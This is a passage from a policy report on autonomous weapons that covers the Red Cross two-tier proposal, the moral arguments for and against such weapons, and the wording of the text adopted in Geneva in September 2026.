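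The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years, and the argument over removing them drew public attention to how little American law restricts autonomous weapons. But the limits lasted only as long as the Pentagon was willing to accept them. An act of Congress would be harder to avoid, because it would apply whichever supplier the Pentagon used and would not rely on a company to enforce it, though it would bind only the United States.

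## The Red Cross proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others. The bans would cover weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and weapons that target people. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The ICRC published its proposal on 12 May 2021 and suggested treaty wording for parts of it in August 2026. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the aim is to prevent the use of the most unacceptable weapons, not to ban all autonomous weapons.

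### The two bans

Whether a weapon counts as unpredictable would depend on its use as well as its design. The ICRC says users must understand the sensors, the target profile and the risk of error well enough to predict the weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". A heat sensor that finds tanks reliably on a cold night might mistake warm parked cars for tanks on a hot afternoon, so the same drone could be legal in some conditions and illegal in others.

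Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's original directive, told Defense One (2021) to expect arguments over what "unpredictable" means. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, but almost all software that recognises vehicles on camera learned to do so from examples. On a broad reading, the ban would cover nearly every drone that searches for targets by video. Elsewhere in the same paper, however, the ICRC is most concerned about software that keeps changing after launch. A narrower reading would allow recognition software that stays fixed after training, because it is more consistent and testers can measure its error rate.

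Swarms raise a similar difficulty. The ICRC thinks a commander could only estimate the probability of what a complex swarm would do, and doubts that this is enough. Commanders already rely on probabilities when they fire artillery, whose shells scatter around the target, but unlike with a swarm, gunners know roughly how far a shell can stray.

The ban on targeting people is clearer. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording closely resembles the description of the anti-personnel mines that most states banned in 1997.

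The proposed ban on targeting people depends on what a weapon's sensor looks for. This ban would not cover a drone that searched for tanks, even though it could kill their crews. A drone that searched for human shapes would be illegal, even if it flew only over enemy trenches and a supervisor could stop it. This is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, under which three officials could approve such a weapon.

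The ICRC's main reason is the legal one described earlier, that software is unlikely to recognise everyone who is surrendering or wounded. The working paper adds that police might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and that criminals and terrorists might acquire them. Some existing weapons bans already protect people more than objects. States have banned lasers designed to blind people and have banned shooting people with bullets that explode inside the body, but armies may still use lasers and explosive ammunition against equipment.

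### Limits on the remaining weapons

All other autonomous weapons would be subject to a combination of limits:

- they could attack only objects that are military by nature
- they could operate only for a limited time and in a limited area
- they could carry out only a limited number of attacks
- users could activate them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- a person would have to be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off, as far as this is feasible

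A weapon that nobody could supervise would need a mechanism to destroy or disable it. This alternative matters for drones that lose contact with their operators because of jamming, since a strict supervision requirement would rule them out.

Under the working paper's limit on targets, the use of LAWS "is restricted to military objectives by nature." Tanks, missiles, military radars and warships qualify, but a bus does not, even while it is carrying soldiers and an army could lawfully attack it. The ICRC's reason is that the bus may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. Objects that are military by nature are also usually easier to recognise. For example, software that detects the sonar signature of a type of submarine is unlikely to target a merchant ship.

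Earlier versions of the Geneva draft contained this limit, but the July 2026 version did not. The ICRC asked governments to restore it and add the ban on targeting people, but said the draft was a strong enough basis for negotiations even without these changes.

Some older treaties already limit weapons that act on sensors. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts some weapons that release small explosives over an area, but only if they contain fewer than ten. Each explosive must detect and attack a single object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

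On a plain reading, the ICRC's rules would affect the systems described in this report as follows.

| System | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Phalanx gun shooting down missiles at sea | Allowed, with the crew supervising |
| Harpy searching for radars | Allowed only away from civilians, for a limited time and with a self-destruct mechanism |
| Drone searching for tanks | Allowed under the same conditions, if its errors are predictable enough |
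| Drone searching for civilian-type supply trucks | Not allowed |
| Drone or sentry gun that selects people | Banned |
| Drone that follows a target its pilot has marked | Outside the rules |
| Lavender and Maven | Outside the rules |

The limit on targets would hamper Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply lines, because many of the trucks and railway cars it hits probably count as military targets only because of how they are used. Ukraine could still attack them, but a person would have to choose each one.

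### An invented example of the error rate

An example with invented numbers shows why the ICRC wants to keep these weapons away from civilians. Suppose an army has software that correctly identifies 95 per cent of the tanks in view but also marks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as tanks. The army could use it on a busy road network or on a nearly empty plain.

| | Busy roads | Empty plain |
|---|---|---|
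| Tanks present | 10 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 1,000 | 10 |
| Tanks marked, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Civilian vehicles marked, on average | 10 | 0.1 |
| Share of marks that are wrong | 51% | 1% |

On the busy roads, just over half the vehicles that the software marks as targets are civilian, even though it classifies 99 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly. There are so many civilian vehicles that wrongly marking 1 per cent of them produces as many false targets as there are tanks. In general, with T tanks and C civilian vehicles, the share of marked vehicles that are civilian is 0.01C / (0.95T + 0.01C).

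Because the software is the same in both places, the comparison supports restricting where armies use such weapons. Engineers would have to cut the error rate for civilian vehicles from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent to make the busy roads as safe as the plain.

The example also supports a limit on how long the weapon can operate. If 100 new civilian vehicles arrived every hour, the software would wrongly mark about one more each hour, even after the last tank had gone. With a limit of two attacks, the weapon would still hit about one civilian vehicle on average on the busy roads, but it could not go on to hit the other nine.

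The calculation assumes that the software is equally likely to mistake any civilian vehicle for a tank, whereas real errors tend to cluster. The software might misidentify one model of tractor every time. An enemy could also add decoys or park tanks among lorries. The example counts every marked tank as a success, even if a family is walking past it or its crew is trying to surrender. It also doesn't compare the software with a human pilot, who might make more mistakes or fewer.

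It supports the limit on targets only indirectly. If the army searched for pickup trucks instead of tanks, the error rate would be far higher than 1 per cent, because soldiers and civilians drive the same models.

### Where campaigners go further

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, also wants to ban weapons that target people. It would add a ban on systems that do not allow "meaningful human control". In its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), such control means that operators understand the weapon and can limit when, where and against what it operates. Most weapons that fail this test would presumably also fail the ICRC's test of predictability. The wider ban would mainly add predictable weapons that nobody can limit or stop, such as a machine built to guard a stretch of border for years.

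Human Rights Watch wants this ban stated explicitly. According to its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), the Geneva draft discussed in January 2026 required human control but did not prohibit weapons that lack it. Under such a rule, an army could keep a weapon that is almost impossible to control and blame individual officers for misusing it. Human Rights Watch also wanted to delete the word "lethal" from the description of the weapons.

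Both organisations are concerned about police use as well as war. In a 2025 report summarised in the Stop Killer Robots paper, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic warned that autonomous weapons could threaten the right to protest and that biased software could put some groups at greater risk. Developing and testing the weapons would also probably require mass surveillance. A treaty confined to the law of war would not directly stop a police force from using one on a crowd. Even so, Human Rights Watch accepted in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that references to human rights law, and the ban on targeting people, could wait for negotiations.

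The campaign's original ban was probably never meant to cover every weapon that fits the ICRC's definition, and none of the three organisations asks for that now. The campaign began in April 2013 by calling for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate* (2014) said that such weapons did not yet exist, although the Phalanx and the Harpy had been in service for years.

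They still differ in emphasis. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots warned that the talks had focused so much on obeying the law that they might neglect the wider importance of human control. Moral arguments about these weapons also divide over whether human control matters in itself or only because it helps armies obey the law.

### Who is responsible for an unlawful killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument about responsibility in his article *Killer Robots* (2007). He asks the reader to imagine that an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft understands the situation and attacks deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime.

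Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers are not at fault if they warned the army about the risk, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could not foresee. He compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer gave the order to launch, but did not control what the machine chose to do. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer.

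Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, we treat the enemy "like vermin", and the relatives of those killed can't find out who did it or why. He thinks it would be unfair for armies to simply assign the blame to the commander. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

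*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard, 2017) rejects this argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. A more practical answer follows from the ICRC's view, described earlier, that the user must judge every possible strike before launch. An officer who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do has acted wrongly at that moment, whatever it does later. The officer is then to blame for the decision to launch, which the officer controlled.

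This works well for current weapons, and Sparrow largely agrees. He writes that existing systems are like long-range artillery, where the person who fires accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The drones in Ukraine have no reasons of their own for what they do, so his argument does not apply to them. It supports a complete ban on weapons like the one in his story, but for the weapons armies have now, it mainly supports the ICRC's ban on unpredictable ones.

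In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, submitted to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns (2013) points out that commanders are normally liable for subordinates' crimes only if they knew or should have known about them. An officer may not understand a weapon's software well enough to meet that standard. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would often have to do so abroad and without money. Heyns suggests that armies could assign responsibility before each use, install recorders and review the footage of every killing. These measures would restrict how the weapons are used without banning them.

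Requiring human approval would not remove the problem either. Sparrow noted in 2007 that a pilot who relies on a computer to tell friend from foe may not be fully responsible for a mistake. The school in Minab is a recent example. People approved the target, and nobody has publicly accepted the blame.

### Human dignity

Other objections would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. Heyns argues that a person should decide to take a life and bear the moral cost of it, and that machines, which lack "morality and mortality", should not have this power. He applies this to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Soldiers also sometimes show mercy that the law does not require, and he worries that a machine built to meet the legal minimum never would. Still, he recommended only that states adopt national moratoria while a panel of experts worked out a policy.

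Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, presents the objection as a duty. He argues that nobody may give a machine the authority to start using lethal force without a human judging, "in each and every case", whether that force is morally and legally legitimate. A commander who approves a search area and a type of target has not judged each case. The duty therefore rules out far more weapons than the ICRC's proposal does, including a drone that picks out individual tanks with crews inside.

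Anyone who accepts the dignity argument but wants to ban only weapons that target people has to explain why the argument doesn't cover the tank crew, who die because software matched a shape, just as a soldier on foot would. A defender of the ICRC's position could answer that the software identifies a military vehicle and does not reduce a person to a set of measurements. That difference is real, but it probably matters more for drafting a treaty than it does to the crew.

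Critics deny that autonomous weapons are special in this respect. Sparrow argued in a later article that they fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response, calls the supposed difference from widely accepted weapons "illusory". An artillery crew shelling a wood ten kilometres away does not consider the men in it one by one. If this is compatible with their dignity, it is hard to see why a drone that selects one of them is not. Campaigners could reply that the gunners at least chose to fire at that wood at that moment, but the user of an autonomous weapon also chooses an area and a time, so the difference lies in how large the area is and how long the weapon searches it.

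Sharkey (2018) notes that other writers have also criticised the reliance on dignity. The dignity argument supports a ban on targeting people better than it supports restrictions, since limiting when or where a weapon operates doesn't resolve the objection. But the argument cannot easily persuade a government that doesn't already share the intuition behind it, and taken to its conclusion it would forbid many of the weapons the ICRC would allow.

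### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

The main moral argument for autonomous weapons is that they might kill fewer people unlawfully. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building an "ethical governor" into military robots to keep their actions within the laws of war. Heyns opposes the weapons but sets out the wider case for them fairly. A robot does not panic, seek revenge or commit rape. A frightened soldier who sees an unknown figure may shoot at once to stay alive, while a robot could move closer and fire only if fired at. It could also record everything it did.

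On this view, autonomous weapons should be judged against real soldiers, who often break the law, rather than against a perfect machine. Some lawyers go further and argue that if robots proved more lawful than soldiers, armies might have a duty to use them.

One reply is that better technology has not helped civilians much so far. The ICRC writes that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a fair reason to doubt promises of cleaner wars, but people chose most of the targets in those conflicts, so the devastation doesn't show whether software would choose better.

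A stronger objection is that the argument assumes a robot that can wait before firing because it is durable and can shoot back. Armies also buy loitering munitions, which cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and destroy themselves when they attack, so they can't return fire. A loitering munition could crash in a field instead of attacking, but only if its software detected when its assessment of the target was uncertain, and armies under pressure may prefer software that attacks more readily. The armies that use guided drones also haven't published how often they hit the wrong target, which is the evidence most needed to support the argument.

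If the claim proved true, it would weaken the case for a total ban and for a permanent ban on targeting people, since infantry might be safer surrendering to a reliable machine than to an angry soldier. The case for restrictions would remain, because even a very accurate recognition system makes more mistakes on a busy road than on an empty plain. Heyns would have those who want to use autonomous weapons justify each use. A treaty could do the same by immediately banning autonomous weapons that target people and letting its members review the ban if tests showed better results.

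### Escalation and the spread of weapons

Autonomous weapons might also make wars more likely. Leaders hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers would die. Heyns argues that weapons which remove this deterrent could make the use of force seem normal, and that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. If the public would not support sending troops, the alternative to sending robots may be not to fight.

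The obvious objection is that body armour, precision bombs and piloted drones also protect the side that uses them, and few people want to ban those. Heyns answers that a conflict in which only one side takes any risk is no longer really a war. That does not describe the war in Ukraine, where both sides have drones with some autonomy and both have suffered enormous losses. The argument may apply better to a powerful state attacking a weak one, but such a state can already attack at little risk to its own forces with piloted aircraft and cruise missiles.

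Accidental escalation is more specific to autonomy. If two countries' weapons reacted to each other during a crisis, they could exchange fire before anybody understood what had started it. Neither country can test in advance how the weapons would interact, because neither will share its software with the other. Limits on the area a weapon covers and the number of attacks it makes would reduce the danger, as would human supervision where people had time to act. A ban on targeting people would do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because the first exchange would probably be between ships, aircraft or missiles.

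The spread of these weapons is a better argument for that ban. A criminal gang has little use for a drone that hunts for a type of radar, but it could turn one that hunts for people on a crowd, a rival or an ethnic group. The ICRC warns that governments and armed groups could modify such weapons or use them for crimes. A ban would discourage companies from selling finished products and make it harder for a government to defend using these weapons. It would not stop an armed group from combining a cheap drone with free software that detects people. The ICRC's proposed sentence covers only development and use, so a treaty meant to limit the trade would also need to cover transfers.

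### The military objections

Armies are reluctant to give up a weapon their enemies might keep. Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, predicted in 2007 that once one country had weapons that could fight without human oversight, every other country would have a powerful incentive to build them. The ICRC acknowledges that the same reluctance has slowed the elimination of anti-personnel mines and nuclear weapons.

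The Red Cross argues for acting early. It thinks the ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because no army had fielded them, so none had to give anything up. The same is partly true of autonomous weapons that target people, since there is little firm evidence that armies have fielded them widely. But a blinding laser is a distinct device, whereas an army could comply for years with a ban on autonomously targeting people and then break it with a software update. Other governments would have trouble proving the violation, as the Libyan case shows.

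How much this matters depends on what a law-abiding army would lose. Under the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, it could still attack infantry with piloted drones and artillery, although jamming would make some of these less effective. It would lose more by limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature if the enemy ignored that limit and let drones hunt for supply trucks.

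People may be too slow to take part in defence against missiles and swarms of drones. Heyns notes that even a supervisor who can stop a weapon may have no real control if it decides in a tiny fraction of a second. The ICRC's proposal allows for this at sea, where missiles are plainly military and civilians are usually absent.

The proposal works less well on land. Read literally, the condition that no civilians be present would forbid an automatic gun from defending a block of flats or a power station, where it could save civilian lives. A small commercial drone carrying a grenade is also arguably military only because of how it is used, so an automatic defence might not be allowed to shoot it down. Negotiators could fix both problems with an exception, similar to the one in the Pentagon's directive, for supervised weapons that destroy incoming missiles and drones. They would still have to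 deal with falling debris and shells that miss.

Speed is a weaker reason to automate weapons that search for targets, because a truck on a supply road does not have to be destroyed within a second. The usual reason for automating that attack is jamming, which can cut the operator's link to the weapon, and the ICRC accepts in its proposal that supervision will not always be feasible.

The remaining objection is that existing law may be enough. The ICRC's own analysis gives this some support, since it finds that a rigorous legal review should lead a government to adopt many of the proposed limits even without a treaty. A country that carries out such reviews might therefore see little need for one.

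The ICRC replies that a treaty would give soldiers and manufacturers a common standard. It also says, correctly, that its limits would add to existing law, which is the main reason some armies would resist them. A requisitioned lorry full of shells is a lawful target today, and so is a squad of soldiers in an empty field. Under the proposal, no autonomous weapon could select either, even when the attack would harm no civilians. But an engineer or a junior officer could apply the rule without predicting who will be driving the lorry an hour later.

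## The text agreed in Geneva in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) adopted a set of elements, or possible rules for a future agreement. All 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to them, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). The elements describe what LAWS are, restate the rules of war that apply to them, and list measures to keep people in control and accountable. The set is not a treaty, and much of what it asks of governments is already law.

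Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, covers the same subjects as the adopted text, in the same order. He circulated a draft report on 7 July 2026, and the group spent its final week, from 31 August, arguing over it. On the last evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats work past a deadline, and the group adopted the report that night.

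| Subject | December 2025 | Changes by September 2026 | Is it already law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What LAWS are | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target | Parts "operating together"; "capable of"; "loss of life" | No treaty defines them |
| Using weapons that can't comply with the law | Prohibited | Prohibitions remain | Yes |
| Making or transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted on 3 September | Only in part |
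| The role of people | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | Disputed |
| Limits on each use | Types of target, time, area and number of attacks; military objects only | Military-objects limit gone by July; number of attacks gone by the final week | Only in part |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | "Must", according to each state's own obligations | For parties to Additional Protocol I |
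| Testing, training and bias | States "should" act | Measures to reduce risk remain | Mostly not |
| Accountability | Several duties, including to investigate incidents | Shortened | Mostly |

### The wording of paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", without "intervention by a human being operating the system", in a way that "results in loss of life". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari considers the report a breakthrough but the description a mixed success, because it leaves important questions open.

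One question is which parts belong to the weapon. The November 2024 draft, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes, referred to an "integrated combination", and later drafts referred to functional integration. Sari explains that functional integration covered only the parts a weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station would not count. The chair said that "operating together" means essentially the same.

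Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor might find a target, a computer elsewhere might check it, and any of several weapons might attack. These parts work together even if nobody designed them as one weapon, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. A government might then have to carry out a legal review of a data-processing system simply because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

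The delegations don't seem to have agreed on what the change did. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the meeting on 1 September, records that Israel welcomed the new words because "functionally integrated" was ambiguous and potentially too broad, while South Africa welcomed them because they accommodate weapons that work as part of a wider set of systems.

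States also disagreed over whether to describe a system by its purpose or by what it can do, and the words "is capable of" settled the matter. Israel wanted the text to describe parts that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target, which would link them to a purpose. Britain, Germany, Canada and others wanted the word "can". In a statement for the record on 4 September, the chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose.

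A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a drone from the description by marketing it as piloted. But it is unclear how much work a drone can need to become autonomous and still count as "capable" of autonomy. It presumably qualifies if a crew only has to change a setting, and probably doesn't if a programmer would first have to write new software. Many of the drones in Ukraine may be somewhere in between.

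Governments also disagreed about lethality. The December text mentioned loss of life only to say that a weapon still counts as a LAWS when someone uses it just to injure people or damage objects. In the final week, the chair proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence. Israel, Japan and Greece supported this. Belgium feared that it would exclude weapons with no inherent ability to kill, such as cyber weapons, and Denmark pointed out that the rules on weapons in international humanitarian law (IHL) do not depend on lethality. Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise.

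The adopted phrase, "in a way that results in loss of life", looks even narrower, but the chair said in his statement that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, so a weapon only has to be able to kill. A drone that destroys an empty radar still counts if it could have killed a crew, but a device that could only jam or stun probably does not, which is roughly what Belgium feared.

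### Targets that people have chosen

Subparagraph (a) covers what people decide before an attack. A weapon still counts as a LAWS if people have set only its potential targets or their characteristics, such as the shape of a tank. It does not count as one if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets".

The distinction is necessary because people always play some part in identifying targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that someone has to build the target profile and decide how closely an object must match it. Without the subparagraph, a government could argue that a human had chosen the target by doing this programming, and that it therefore had no autonomous weapons.

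The chair explained that a specific group is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets within which the system decides what to attack. Norway had given examples on 1 September, after discussing the wording with him. A vehicle with a known number plate is a specific target, and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, even if the operator has singled out each of them. The chair's explanation, like the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, sets no limit on the size of a group.

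States found it harder to agree on timing. A truck that an operator marks at noon may be carrying civilians by three o'clock. After Brazil raised the issue, the chair proposed that the exclusion apply only when people had also determined "the moment of engagement". China objected that since the First World War soldiers have had weapons that the target sets off, and that nobody can know in advance when one will strike. The proposal would therefore have brought many simple weapons into the description. Israel thought only the choice of target mattered. Britain preferred to refer to the "circumstances" of the engagement, the United States preferred "timing of attack", and Singapore wanted personnel to take the anticipated circumstances into account. When the chair explained the exclusion on 4 September, he did not mention time.

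### Three systems under the description

A drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked, such as one with the Ukrainian Underdog guidance module, falls outside paragraph 25 even if it loses its radio link, because a person determined the specific target. This presumably remains true if the software switches to another vehicle by mistake, since the exclusion depends on what the operator chose.

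The case is harder if the same drone can also search for targets. Suppose a Hornet's software could pick a truck by itself when the connection failed. The drone would then have every capability in paragraph 25 and meet the main sentence, which is about what a system can do. But the exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack, so it would apply whenever an operator had approved the target, and the drone could be a LAWS on one flight and not on the next. Rules on design and testing would make sense only if they covered the drone either way, because its manufacturer doesn't know how a crew will use it.

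A munition that searches an area for any tank is a much clearer case. It is a LAWS because "any tank" is a class of targets. Russia's V2U is also a LAWS if it works as Ukrainian analysts believe, and the Ukrainian drones that search a map square for launchers or radars are too, if they work as the defence ministry describes. The tank-seeking munition would fall outside the description if its crew sent it to attack the tanks in one particular column. A supervisor with a stop button probably makes no difference, since the weapon could still complete the attack without intervention.

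Software that only lists targets is not a LAWS by itself because it can't engage anything. A program like Lavender and the aircraft that carry out the strikes might be a combination "operating together", but the exclusion would normally apply because officers approve each target. A 20-second approval would apparently be enough, as the chair did not mention any minimum standard of care. If an army let the program send coordinates straight to armed drones without anyone's approval, the program and the drones would together be a LAWS. The loose wording that worries Sari is useful here because an army could not avoid the description by moving target selection to a computer at headquarters.

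### Prohibitions that restate the law

The December text prohibits the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise can't comply with IHL. It also prohibits aiming them at civilians, and using them if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". According to the chair's later summary, the adopted set includes prohibitions. On 3 September, Switzerland thought the revised draft kept the logic of the two-tier approach.

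All of this is existing law. The rule on effects comes closest to the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but the words "as required by IHL" restrict it to what the law already forbids. The December text omits the organisation's proposed ban on weapons that target people. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* ("Killer robots without red lines"), wrote in a headline that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted the control over them. That criticism is fair if a red line means a ban on something previously legal. Restating the law still has some value, because a government that joined the consensus will find it harder to argue that the old rules don't apply to new software.

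One clause in the December text would have gone further by providing that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that can't comply with IHL. States could keep the smallest number necessary for training and developing countermeasures, and would have to destroy these when they no longer needed them. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons but has no comparable ban on stockpiling or selling the ones that fail.

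The chair removed this paragraph on 3 September, a day before the changes that later made the news. He said some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, according to the United Nations transcript, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of such weapons being diverted after a sale. The deletion matters because almost all the remaining text concerns armies that use these weapons, and several of the main producers sell them abroad.

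### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The December text said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that LAWS comply with international law. During the final week the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgement". Delegates argued about this for hours, because the word "human" no longer clearly described the control.

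Israel supported the change, saying that the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation, whereas people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. Britain agreed with the new word order because human action is only one of the controls an army applies to its weapons. Pakistan answered that only people can limit an area or set a target profile, so "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Norway was very sceptical of the reversal and called even the old phrase "a major concession", but was willing to accept the new one if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance.

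The chair's draft tried to do that by adding that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine that the use of the weapon will comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that the word "provided" would let a government satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. Israel objected that the passage might require a human determination for every use, which IHL does not demand.

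Ireland proposed that people should also "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway thought Singapore had misread the proposal. It argued that if the law requires a commander to make a judgement at a certain moment, the commander must be able to act on it then, but need not steer the weapon all the time. Norway cited the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which may require a new assessment when circumstances change.

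Norway's reading seems stronger for weapons that search for a long time. If a commander learns that refugees have entered the search area but can't recall the drone, the judgement made before launch is no longer much use. The reading is less helpful for drones under heavy jamming, because a crew can't act on a new judgement without a link. An army could still shorten the flight so that less can change during it.

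The adopted set requires control and human judgement "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair's summary a week later in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The reversed order therefore survived, and so did a version of the American wording on which law applies. Bangladesh, Pakistan and Panama had wanted a broader reference to international law. Norway thought the American version amounted to much the same, since it includes any human rights law that applies during a war. But it does not cover police use of these weapons in peacetime.

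The ICRC and Israel both saw nothing new in the requirement, but they drew different conclusions. The ICRC told the meeting that IHL does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. It concluded that armies must already exercise such control. Israel denied that human judgement and control is a separate rule of IHL, and concluded that it is only one possible means of obeying other rules.

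### Measures for each use and across a weapon's life

A list of measures sets out most of what the requirement means in practice. Under the December version, states should keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention. They should also be able to deactivate it in time or equip it to destroy or disable itself.

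Delegations disagreed over whether the listed measures were duties or examples. The ICRC, supported by Egypt, argued that every measure is necessary and that the wording is already general, since it sets no maximum area or duration. The United States, South Korea, Israel and Canada regarded the measures as options to choose from depending on the situation. The chair's solution was an opening phrase that made them neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway praised as "quite clever". Everyone could agree to this phrase, but a lawyer advising a commander cannot use it to determine whether a time limit is compulsory.

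By then the draft also no longer included the limit on the number of attacks. Norway, Nigeria, Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The chair's side considered it part of the "scale" of an operation, but a numerical limit is easier to program and check than a limit on scale. The chair did not mention restoring it when he presented his revision on 3 September.

Under the December text, states should also take steps long before an attack. They should review LAWS for legality, review them again after significant changes, test them in realistic simulations, train their operators, and reduce bias in data and automation bias. Parties to Additional Protocol I have long had to conduct legal reviews. Most of the other measures would be new as international commitments, although the Pentagon's directive already requires much of the testing and training.

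The December text introduced these measures with the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", followed by "should". In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) recommended deleting the phrase so that negotiators could turn the measures into obligations. The adopted set does require that people can understand how LAWS work and what effects to expect. An earlier draft would have had states ensure that people actually understand this, but the chair thought nobody could guarantee that. These measures apply only to LAWS, so the one on automation bias would not have covered the use of Maven before the strike on the school in Minab.

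### Accountability

Under the December text, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about lethal autonomous weapons systems, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States must ensure individual accountability, prevent and punish violations, and have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations of international humanitarian law. They should also give operators controls they can understand.

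Most of this is established law, which obliges states to prosecute war crimes and commanders to prevent them. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the statement that responsibility can't pass to machines. The principle is useful, but it doesn't identify who is responsible when a programmer, a commander and an operator have all taken reasonable care.

The duty to investigate incidents was potentially the most useful clause, since outsiders can rarely tell how a weapon chose its target. But it covered only internal procedures, not publication or outside access to a weapon's logs. On 3 September the chair said he had shortened one of the accountability paragraphs to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". This was probably the paragraph on investigations.

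### The deletions of the last day

Three weeks after the session, The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards on the final day. They spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of the Post's report by the Indian news agency IANS. The UN's cameras were off, and civil society observers were out of the room. Each delegation had about 10 legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. According to a summary on the Chinese news site ifeng.com, the changes came too quickly for smaller delegations to keep up. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions.

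The public record fits this account. The draft of 3 September had at least 47 paragraphs before its recommendations. When Turkey spoke the next day, paragraph 46 was part of the recommendations, so the drafters must have deleted or merged at least two paragraphs. Human Rights Watch separately blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. But some of the three deletions that the Post described match the drafts and the chair's summary of the adopted set better than others.

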